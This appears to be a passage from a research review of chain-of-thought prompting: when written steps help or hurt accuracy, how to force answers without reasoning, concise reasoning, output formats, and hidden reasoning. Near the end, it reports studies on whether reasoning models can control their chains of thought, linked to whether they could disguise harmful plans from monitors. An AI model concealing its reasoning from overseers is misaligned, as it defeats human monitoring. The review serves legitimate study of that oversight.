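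In the face task, the model saw one person and had to find the same person among five pictures. All six models that could handle images scored lower with written steps, although for one the difference could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell only 3 points, from 97.8% to 94.8%.

In the task with exceptions, the model had to learn whether each of ten vehicles belonged to a warm or a cold climate. It went through the list up to 15 times, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as driving on glaciers, indicated the correct label for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate, so the model could get every answer right by memorizing the label for each plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it reached a perfect score in the second or third round. When it wrote out steps, it was still getting about eight out of ten after 15 rounds, the score it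 would get by relying on the one feature alone.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. Written steps greatly helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B spot contradictions but lowered the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus by a few points. They made no significant difference on the cups task. In the apartment task, they helped Claude models at every level of difficulty, while Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

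To check whether this was a good way to find failures, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 50 results at random from the larger set 100,000 times, and no draw had as large an average drop in accuracy. This comparison makes their result look more unlikely than it is, because it treats the 50 results as independent when they come from only six tasks, with many models tested on the same task.

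### Why the steps might do harm

Liu and colleagues suggest that people and language models share some of the limits of language. Fine visual differences are hard to put into words, and explaining something in words encourages broad, simple rules. Their conference poster gives the example of faces, which people recognize by how the parts relate but describe feature by feature. The other three tasks are hard for people because of limits that models do not share, such as limited memory or no training in logic. This account correctly separates the three tasks with consistent losses from the three without, but the researchers acknowledge that changes they made to adapt the tasks may also have removed the effect.

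The easier versions of two tasks fit the account less well. In the original face task, all the pictures matched the same description of features such as age, hair and eye color, so describing them could not help the model choose. In the easier version, the descriptions could differ, which should have made words more useful, but written steps still lowered accuracy by a similar amount. In the easier vehicle task, a simple two-valued feature predicted every label correctly. A preference for simple rules should have led the models to that feature, but written steps still slowed them down.

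On the vehicle task, written steps worked as well as direct answers when the prompt firmly told the model to match license plates, so the harm came from the strategy the model chose by default. Similar guidance on the grammar task helped somewhat but left most of the gap, so a bad choice of strategy does not fully explain the harm there.

Another possibility is that any text between the examples and the answer lowers accuracy. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that require finding a rule from a few examples. Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average than answers given after a chain of thought. When the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering, accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. When the researchers instead moved the model's own reasoning before the examples,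 accuracy was substantially higher than with an ordinary chain of thought.

Distance is therefore part of the problem, and it is unrelated to the limits of language. It could also account for some of the loss in the grammar task, where the model likewise has to answer from a set of examples. But it can't be the whole explanation, because something in the content of the steps was also misleading the models. On two of the problem sets, reciting or counting did less harm than real reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. Reasoning also gave worse results than no reasoning even when it was placed before the examples.

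Zheng and colleagues traced this to the rules the models wrote down. Models were worse at finding the correct rule than at applying it when the researchers supplied it. On MiniSCAN, a set of translations into an invented language, models both found and applied the correct rule for only 5.3% of the problems, but their chains of thought led to the right answer for 16.7%. Many correct answers therefore seem to have come after the model wrote down a wrong rule. This supports a narrower version of Liu and colleagues' explanation, in which written steps lower accuracy when a model can pick up a pattern from examples but can't state it correctly, and then relies on what it stated.

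The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 12 times as many tokens as four ordinary models answering directly, but its average score on three of the problem sets was about the same: 26.8%, compared with 22.5% to 28.4%. Two other reasoning models did worse, even though longer reasoning gives a model the chance to propose a rule, test it and revise it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models also often did worse than ordinary ones in games such as chess and blackjack with hidden rules. They argue that errors grow as one reasoning step builds on another.

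Reasoning still makes newer models less accurate on some kinds of question. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense given to models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes correct and further reasoning led it to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models failed more often at working out what other people believe when their reasoning was longer. Capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced these failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them, though harder questions may also prompt longer reasoning.

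## Asking for an answer alone and forcing one

When a model is asked for only the answer but writes out some reasoning anyway, the measured gain from a chain of thought is too small. Ariel and colleagues call this spontaneous reasoning. They measured how common it is and whether it changes which models seem to benefit from a chain of thought.

Of 20 published comparisons checked, which covered chains of thought and other prompting methods, only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the researchers asked for the final answer, showed examples with bare answers or just posed the question, but did not limit how much the model could write.

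### Three conditions, 29 models

Ariel and colleagues gave the same questions to 29 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They turned off any built-in reasoning mode and tested each model with a chain of thought, with a request for the answer alone, and with a forced answer. They limited forced answers to 16 tokens, enough for a number or a short phrase but not a worked solution.

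The team used the 1,319 school math problems in the GSM8K test set, 398 competition problems from MATH-500, and 25 logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. After finishing that analysis, the team checked its findings on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Small changes in a prompt can change accuracy, so the team ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn templates and averaged the results.

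### How often models reason anyway

The team counted a requested answer as long if it was longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. Length alone doesn't show that a reply contains reasoning, so they used another model, Claude Opus 5, to check a sample of 2,525 replies for at least one step that the question did not already state, such as a calculation. The model's labels matched those of each of two human raters on about 85% of replies, and the raters agreed with each other on 82%.

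| Questions | Requested answers that were long | Long answers with a reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that roughly 27%, 29% and 14% of all requested answers contained reasoning. At most 1% of the short answers contained any reasoning. Individual models varied widely around these averages. On GSM8K, some never gave a long answer and others always did.

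The extra writing improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% on the same questions with a forced answer and 46.9% with a chain of thought.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behavior in a separate test of six models. When told to "give the final answer directly without any reasoning", the models still wrote out an inference in 62% of replies to math problems, but in only 5% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 0.1% of replies to yes-or-no questions. The form of the question matters even when its content stays the same. With its reasoning mode off and no instruction to omit its working, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer to 62.5% of a set of numerical questions when it just had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, to 10.5% when it had to choose from a list, and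 to none when it had to produce the number itself.

The table shows how the instruction affected the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully switched off when they were tested on GSM8K. The last column compares each model's accuracy with its accuracy in the same mode without the instruction.

| Model | Replies with only an answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 points |
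| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 points |

The models that followed the answer-only instruction lost a lot of accuracy, while those that ignored it lost none. As a result, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% and the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 44.4%. Using these scores to measure direct answering would rank the two models in the wrong order.

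Part of the cause seems to be training. Some models are labeled "Instruct" and meant to reply directly, but Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, reports that several recent ones write thousands of tokens on competition math. The Instruct version of Qwen3 4B scored nearly 30 points higher than the original model did with its thinking mode off. Models with a switchable reasoning mode have a similar problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, reduced it but did not eliminate it by changing the training data and the order of training. These changes cut the length of replies with reasoning off by almost half on one math test, and the models' use of words like "wait" fell from 5,917 times to 522.

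### Rewording the request

Models that reason spontaneously might score higher only because they are better at math. To test this, Ariel and colleagues reran the math questions with four wordings of the sentence that asks for the final answer and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The share of long answers varied between wordings by at least 20 percentage points for 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. Every one of these models was more accurate when it wrote long answers more often, while the accuracy of its forced answers barely changed. This is good evidence that the writing itself raises the score, because each model is compared only with itself.

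They also tried two more extreme wordings on GSM8K. When the prompt did not mention working, nearly every reply was long. When it included "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of replies were still long. Average accuracy for forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings.

The answer a model gives when asked for an answer alone therefore depends heavily on one sentence of the prompt. On GSM8K, changing that sentence switched which of two models gained more from a chain of thought in 13% of model pairs, but in only 1% when forced answers were the baseline.

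### Correcting for long answers

The effect is especially large in Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba that was more accurate on both math tests than any other model in the study. With its reasoning mode off, a chain of thought raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The 2.7-point gain probably understates how much Qwen4-Max relies on written steps, because 79% of its requested answers were long, and all 80 of the long answers to math questions that Claude read contained reasoning.

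A simple formula links the two gains. Let C, R and F be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, a requested answer and a forced answer, and let w be the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then requested accuracy is a weighted average of the other two:

R = wC + (1 − w)F

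Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain over requested answers:

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

Multiplying the gain over forced answers by the correction factor 1 − w therefore gives an estimate of the gain over requested answers. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the factor is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, so the estimated gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured gain of 2.7. The table also gives the results for 100 questions each from GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

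| Questions | Long answers (w) | Gain over forced answers | Estimated gain over requested answers | Measured gain over requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

The assumptions are only roughly true. Across the 29 models, long answers on MATH-500 were about nine points less accurate than chain-of-thought answers, partly because many contained no reasoning. The formula also assumes that the questions a model answers briefly are typical, but models tended to write more on harder ones. The formula is useful mainly because a tester can find w by counting tokens, without an answer key. On math, 50 questions were enough to estimate w well.

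The correction failed on HotpotQA, where many correct answers are long names. Only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained reasoning, so w mostly measured the length of the names. A 64-token cutoff did not fix this, because it missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning. There was also little to correct, as a chain of thought raised accuracy over forced answers by only 0.7 points in the median model. Differences that small can change how models rank for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as whether they use the answer box properly.

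### Which conclusions change

Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of the 29 models to see which gained more from a chain of thought. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the result for 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the set of questions. Switching to another prompt template reversed only 4% to 8%. Some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines also changed order. Applying the correction factor to the gains over forced answers reduced the number of reversed pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

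The choice also affects whether stronger models seem to gain more. The team compared each model's gain with its accuracy when answering directly. The table shows how much more models gained, on average, for each ten points of direct accuracy.

| Questions | Direct answers requested | Direct answers forced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.2 points | +3.4 points |
| MATH-500 | +0.3 points | +10.7 points |
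| BIG-Bench Hard | +3.3 points | +8.2 points |

Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. If a model reasons spontaneously when asked for an answer alone, its accuracy on that baseline rises and its measured gain from step-by-step prompts falls, so it looks both stronger and less in need of written steps. Ariel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an outside measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Gains rose with capability under both baselines and more steeply with forced answers, but the difference between the baselines was statistically clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. The requested baseline probably understates how much stronger models benefit from written steps, though it is uncertain by how much on math.

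Kojima and colleagues had reported that larger models gain more from "Let's think step by step". Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes, and found mixed results. On MATH-500, the gain rose with model size in seven series when answers were requested but in only four when they were forced. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones.

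Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help most with symbolic tasks held up better. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain over asking for an answer alone was 14.5 points larger for symbolic tasks than for language tasks, and the gain over forcing an answer was 18.2 points larger.

The choice of baseline even reversed the average effect of five-shot prompting on GSM8K. Five examples with bare answers lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points but raised that of forced answers by 2.9 points. The examples led the models to answer briefly, reducing the share of long requested answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. They may have helped the models answer directly while removing the larger benefit of reasoning in writing.

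This result also makes the survey of published comparisons look less worrying. Of the 16 comparisons that left the direct answer unconstrained, four, including the one by Wei and colleagues, used examples that gave answers without reasoning. Those examples probably discouraged the models from reasoning, although nothing prevented it.

### Whether a forced opening disturbs the model

The prefill and the cut-off may be unlike anything in the model's training. If that lowers the model's accuracy, the measured gain from step-by-step prompting over forced answers overstates how much the steps help.

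The most direct check uses questions that a model answered briefly without being forced. Neither the requested nor the forced reply contains reasoning, so any difference comes from the prefill and the cut-off. In the median model, forced answers to these questions were 0.1 points more accurate than requested ones on MATH-500 and 3.4 points more accurate on GSM8K. However, these tended to be the easier questions, and the check can't rule out harm on questions where the model would have written more, because forcing an answer there also removes the reasoning.

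The prefill had a large effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but in the opposite direction from the objection. This model rarely wrote long answers, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% when it was asked for an answer alone to 50.7% when it was forced to give one. With this model excluded, switching the baseline still reversed 18% of pairs on both math tests. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), which scored only the first token of each reply, also reports that a prefill improved accuracy, and that it worked better than an instruction to answer only with one of the options.

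Lei and colleagues found a drop in accuracy that seems to support the objection, but nearly all of it came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they began replies with "The answer is" and an open answer box, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 74.7% across four models. These models rarely write reasoning for such questions, so losing it can't explain the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the box empty or unclosed in about 28% of its replies. In one case it closed the box immediately and then wrote that the answer was no, because Hawaii is a state. The other three models, all from the Qwen family, each lost less than a percentage point with the two sets of yes-or-no questions weighted equally in both conditions.

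Formatting errors of this kind can make a forced answer look much worse than it is. Ariel and colleagues tested a later DeepSeek model on BIG-Bench Hard, and its forced answers scored 19.8% when only the required format counted and 65.8% when correct answers in other formats counted too. The team therefore repeated its main comparison with the more lenient scoring, and in a separate run it limited the models to the possible answers to each BIG-Bench Hard question. About a fifth of pairs still changed order in both cases. Unreadable answers don't fully explain the reversals, but they can still lower a single model's forced score, so researchers should check its raw replies before attributing a low score to the lack of reasoning.

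### Which baseline to use

The right baseline for a company that plans to ask its models for short answers is the requested answer, prompted with the exact wording the company will use. If a model reasons a little anyway, its users get the benefit and the company pays for the tokens. Ariel and colleagues estimated how much a team loses by using the wrong baseline when it can afford a chain of thought for only a third of its models and picks those that gain most. If the team used requested answers in practice but picked models by their gains over forced ones, it lost an extra 13.1 points of gain per chosen model on MATH-500, 8.8 on GSM8K and 3.0 on BIG-Bench Hard. With the opposite mistake, it lost 2.4 to 3.0 points. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can test half of the questions each way, which limited the larger of the two losses on all four sets of questions.

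Forced answers are better than requested ones for finding out what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of this ability on 43 sets of tasks, prompted by the same concern about oversight as the work of Balesni and colleagues. Requesting an answer is a poor way to test the ability unless the tester checks that the reply contains no working, and even that check isn't enough for models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off.

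## Shorter reasoning and reasoning the user does not see

A company that pays per token may want to reduce written reasoning without eliminating it. It can ask the model for shorter steps or, with many reasoning models, choose a lower effort setting. Either change usually makes replies cheaper. How much accuracy drops depends on what the model leaves out and how long it has to answer.

### Five words per step

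In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step but to use at most five words per step. Nothing enforced the limit. The prompt also contained a few solved problems with short steps that the researchers had written by hand. In one example, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left, and the model must work out how many he gave away. The table shows the full draft and a condensed version of the ordinary chain of thought.

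| Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | Jason starts with 20 lollipops and ends with 12. The number he gave to Denny is the difference between the two. Starting number − number left = number given. 20 − 12 = 8. So Denny received 8 lollipops. |
| Chain of Draft | 20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8 |

The draft keeps the calculation without the story in the problem. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens per reply in parentheses.

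| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 53.3% (1) | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 64.6% (1) | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| GPT-4o | No | 56.9% (2) | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 61.9% (5) | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |

With solved examples, the drafts used about a fifth as many tokens as a full chain of thought and kept most of its accuracy gain. But the share of wrong answers roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9% for GPT-4o. According to the paper's summary, drafts match or surpass a full chain of thought with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. That figure comes from an easier test, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. On that test, Claude's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3% while its replies shrank from 189 tokens to 14.

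The method also depends heavily on the solved examples. Without them, Claude's drafts were only 3.6 points more accurate than its direct answers. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because models have seen little text in this clipped style during training. Small models lost more accuracy even with examples. Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.1% with a chain of thought, 43.1% with drafts and 7.2% with direct answers.

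### Whether the extra words matter

A draft has fewer words than an ordinary chain of thought, but it may also contain fewer ideas, and either difference could explain the lost accuracy. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to keep the ideas the same while varying the length. They had each of 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired a shorter reply with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, using copies with the numbers hidden.

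Without this pairing, longer replies from one small Qwen model were less likely to be right, because models tend to write more on attempts that are going badly. That pattern disappeared among replies with the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer replies of independently trained reasoning models were only 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of smaller models trained on a larger model's reasoning, the longer replies were 1.9 points more accurate. On GSM8K, length also helped some models without reasoning training, including a Mistral model that gained 7.9 points.

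Wang and Reid then looked at what the longer replies added. When the longer reply was right and the shorter one wrong, the longer reply was no more likely to restate the problem or elaborate on a step than in the opposite case. It was more likely to check a result, especially in the DeepSeek family. In a related test, padding a concise solution with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Real reasoning of about the same length did better than the padding in all six models tested.

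A prompt for shorter reasoning should therefore do little harm if it removes repetition, and more if it removes checks. But both replies in each pair came from ordinary prompting, so the result may not hold for steps as short as those in Chain of Draft.

### Finishing sooner and reasoning better

All these comparisons use finished replies. If a user needs an answer by a deadline, the quality of the answer partway through also matters. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured this by cutting off a model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, closing the reasoning block and taking the answer option with the highest probability. If a run had already finished, they used the answer it gave.

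On 500 questions from MMLU Pro, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning. It scored 60.0% when its reasoning was cut off after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, which was almost the same as with no cut-off. The first 512 tokens raised accuracy more than the 6,144 tokens between the last two cut-offs did. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points when the researchers swapped in reasoning of the same length from a different question, so the content of the reasoning mattered here too.

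They then tested whether instructions make the model use its early tokens better. One prompt stated a token limit and told the model to choose a suitable strategy and answer once it had enough evidence. This shortened reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit had little effect. On GPQA Diamond, the median reasoning length was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. The model stayed within the 512-token limit in only 1.9% of runs. At the same cut-off, accuracy with and without the prompt differed by two points or less. Only one of the eight differences, a gain of 2.0 points on MMLU Pro at 512 tokens, was clearly larger than chance would explain.

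An instruction without a number worked better: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." Median length on MMLU Pro fell from 1,083 tokens to 679, and accuracy at the 512-token cut-off rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. At the 2,048-token cut-off, accuracy rose by 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

A gain like this can arise because runs finish sooner or because the reasoning itself is better. Suppose one run on a question finishes after 400 tokens and another would need 3,000. A cut-off at 512 tokens leaves the short run's answer intact but interrupts the long run, which may then guess poorly. The short run can therefore score higher even if its reasoning was no better, line for line. To see whether the reasoning itself had changed, Carlon and colleagues looked at pairs of runs in which neither had finished at the cut-off.

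For the concise instruction, these pairs accounted for 2.5 of the 3.8 points. The instruction was still in the prompt when the model gave its answer, which might have helped. But with the instruction removed at that stage, the concise runs in these pairs were still 2.7 points more accurate than the ordinary ones. So the instruction made the model finish sooner and slightly improved its unfinished reasoning. The share of runs that had finished with the right answer by 512 tokens rose much more than overall accuracy did, from 18.2% to 31.9%, because the model could often give the right answer before it had finished reasoning.

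### Effort settings

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. Each setting is a line of text in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. Ronacher shows that the line for low effort is "Reasoning: low". The model learned in training how much to write after each version of the line. One program requests maximum effort from DeepSeek's model with a paragraph of instructions to be thorough. Effort settings are therefore instructions in the model's input, like requests for concise reasoning.

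Carlon and colleagues compared gpt-oss at different reasoning-effort settings by cutting off each high-effort run at the length where the lower-effort run on the same question had stopped. At that length, the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. This comparison favors lower effort because the cut always comes where the lower-effort run has finished. With a fixed cut at 512 tokens, lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points, and most of that lead came from questions where only the lower-effort run had finished. Where neither had finished, accuracy did not clearly differ. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish.

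Low effort therefore suits a tight deadline, but its answers can be overconfident. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000. This happened in at most 12% of the high-effort runs cut at the same length. Someone who uses these probabilities to decide which answers to double-check would miss many errors.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

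Software that processes a model's replies often needs them in a fixed format, such as JSON, which stores each item under a label. A developer might ask for fields labeled "reasoning" and "answer". Their order matters, because a model that fills in the answer first has to produce it without any written steps.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *Let Me Speak Freely?* while testing whether fixed formats make models less accurate. In one task, the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, which makes it produce valid JSON, than when the prompt only asked for JSON. All of its JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reason.

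*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before reasoning with answering after it. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer first, it lost between 22% and 67% of its reasoning-first accuracy, depending on the set of questions. On GSM8K, it got only about 23% right with the answer first. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lost at most 14% of its reasoning-first accuracy. A diffusion model starts with a reply that is all blanks and fills them in over many rounds, usually starting with the tokens it gives the highest probability. It can therefore fill in the reasoning before the answer even when the answer comes first in the reply.

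LLaDA filled in the answer by about round 10 of 256 on simple additions, and at about round 203 on the hardest formulas. When the researchers made it fill in the blanks from left to right, it wrote the answer to those same formulas by round 13. Dream, a diffusion model built from an ordinary language model, lost 46% on GSM8K, so being a diffusion model is not enough to prevent the loss. The result for ordinary models agrees with the early control in which Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer and found no benefit on math.

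The order of the fields doesn't explain everything that Tam and colleagues found. They concluded that fixed formats in general reduce reasoning ability, and Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, which makes software for fixed-format output, and so has an interest in the result, but the main criticisms are easy to check. One of the JSON prompts for Llama 3 8B never mentioned JSON or the fields it should contain, and only told the model to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was. The plain-text prompts did describe the expected format.

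Kurt rewrote the prompt, put the reasoning field first and gave a worked example. Llama 3 8B then scored 77% on the last-letter task when software enforced the JSON format and 73% when the same prompt only requested it. Enforcing the format also gave slightly higher scores on GSM8K and a task with shuffled objects.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) reproduced these results for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini. On shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in plain text and between 79.7% and 89.8% with three ways of producing JSON. Adding three solved examples widened the gap. The poor prompts therefore explain much of the original result, but at least one model also lost accuracy with better prompts.

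Later work separates two possible causes. A prompt that requests a format may distract the model from the problem. The software that enforces the format may also lower accuracy, because it changes what the model writes by blocking any token that would break the format's rules. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured both effects in six open-weight models. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model reason or answer freely before it produced the required format recovered most of the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format but no software enforced it. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 when software forced it to write XML, another data format.

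Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking tokens is harmless if the model has already finished its reasoning. Suppose the model then has a 60% chance of giving the correct answer, a 25% chance of giving a wrong answer in the permitted format, and a 15% chance of breaking the format. Blocking text that breaks the format raises the chance of a correct answer to 60/85, or about 71%. The paper proves that such blocking never lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided the rules permit that answer. In its tests, accuracy with the format enforced matched or exceeded accuracy without enforcement when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The proof takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover rules that apply while the model is still reasoning.

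These results suggest that developers should put the reasoning field first or let the model reason before it starts writing in the required format. A reasoning model reasons first by default, so the order of the visible fields should matter much less.

### Switching the reasoning off

An answer-only instruction doesn't stop a reasoning model from reasoning before its visible reply. Developers can't turn this reasoning off in the latest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

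Some slightly older models do let users turn reasoning off. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning set to "none" and to "medium". With the necessary definitions in its system prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 91.25% without reasoning and 100% with it. When the same definitions were in a block of JSON, it scored 78.75% without reasoning and 100% with it. Reasoning therefore added about 9 or 21 points, depending only on the layout of the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in every case, so the test was too easy to show whether it benefited from reasoning.

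Testers who run an open-weight model themselves have more control. Ronacher describes a program that turns off a DeepSeek model's reasoning with a prefill. The program writes the marker that closes the reasoning block, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. There is no such prefill for gpt-oss, which may reason or answer directly. A model with its reasoning turned off may still reason elsewhere in its output. Ronacher reports that some older models wrote their thoughts in terminal commands and discarded the output. Others may reason in the reply, as many models do when asked for only an answer.

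How much of the reasoning a user can see also varies by model. Open-weight models show the full text, Claude shows a summary, and OpenAI's flagships show a token count. Two users could therefore get the same one-line reply to the same question but have very different evidence about how the model reached it.

### Whether models obey instructions about their reasoning

Evidence on related instructions suggests that models often don't apply an answer-only instruction to their hidden reasoning, so a reader can't rely on the instruction to infer anything about that reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The current frontier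 models tested followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

The same models were much better at following instructions about their visible replies. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports compliance rates of 37.8% to 69.3% for those instructions. For instructions about reasoning, the highest rate was 36.1%, from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had usually understood the instructions. In one case, GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted in its reasoning that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

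Larger open-weight models followed these instructions somewhat more often. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made models follow them less often. OpenAI does not know why the scores are so low, but considers them good news for safety. If models can't change the form of their reasoning on request, they may also struggle to disguise a harmful plan from people who read that reasoning. This is indirect evidence, because following a user's instruction is a different task from hiding a goal of one's own. Further training might also make models better at it. The figures include GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 0.3%, but not the flagship models of late 2026.

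These tests concern the wording of the reasoning, but models respond better to a general request for less reasoning. The instruction to be concise cut Qwen3-14B's median reasoning length by more than a third, although the model mostly ignored exact token limits. Asking a reasoning model for only the answer may therefore shorten its hidden reasoning somewhat, but the user has no good reason to assume that the model skipped it.

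### What a one-line reply can tell its reader

If GPT-6.2 Astra answers the Imagine question with just "Yoko Ono", the reply shows only that the model can find the right answer when it is allowed to reason. If the reply were wrong, the reader couldn't tell whether the model had misidentified the performer or the spouse.

The number of reasoning tokens can help show whether the model wrote steps before answering. If it is zero and the visible reply contains only the answer, the model wrote no steps. If it is 300, the model wrote something first, but may not have needed to. A summary of the reasoning that mentions John Lennon is good evidence that the name was in the original reasoning, but a summary without the name is weaker evidence that it was absent, because summaries leave things out. Even the full text would not establish whether the written steps produced the answer.

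To rule out hidden steps altogether, an outside tester needs an open-weight model or one that accepts a setting of "none".

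## Two-hop questions answered without writing the middle step

Once a tester has ruled out hidden reasoning and written working, a correct answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" must come from the model's internal computation alone. The model may have combined two facts or recalled the answer directly, and researchers have spent several years trying to distinguish these cases.

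### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and found that the models often failed the combined question even when they could answer each half. They called this the compositionality gap, which became the usual name for the problem.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap with two functions. Let x be the starting item, f the first relation and g the second. A question falls in the gap if the model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not directly from x to g(f(x)). The tester asks three questions for each item. For the song "Imagine", they are "Who performed 'Imagine'?", "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" and "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The third question falls in the gap if the model gets it wrong but gets the first two right.

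Suppose a model knows both facts for 60 out of 100 two-hop questions and answers 24 of those 60 correctly. The gap consists of the other 36, which the model misses despite knowing both facts. They make up 36% of all the questions but 60% of those where it knew both facts. The 60% figure better measures how well the model combines facts, because the 40 questions it excludes mostly reflect missing knowledge.

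Press and colleagues also proposed a prompt, called self-ask, to narrow the gap. Its worked examples show a model writing a follow-up question, answering it, and only then giving the final answer. On the Imagine question, the model would write a question about who performed the song, answer "John Lennon", and then write a question about who his spouse was. Self-ask is a step-by-step prompt whose fixed layout makes the model write the bridge entity.

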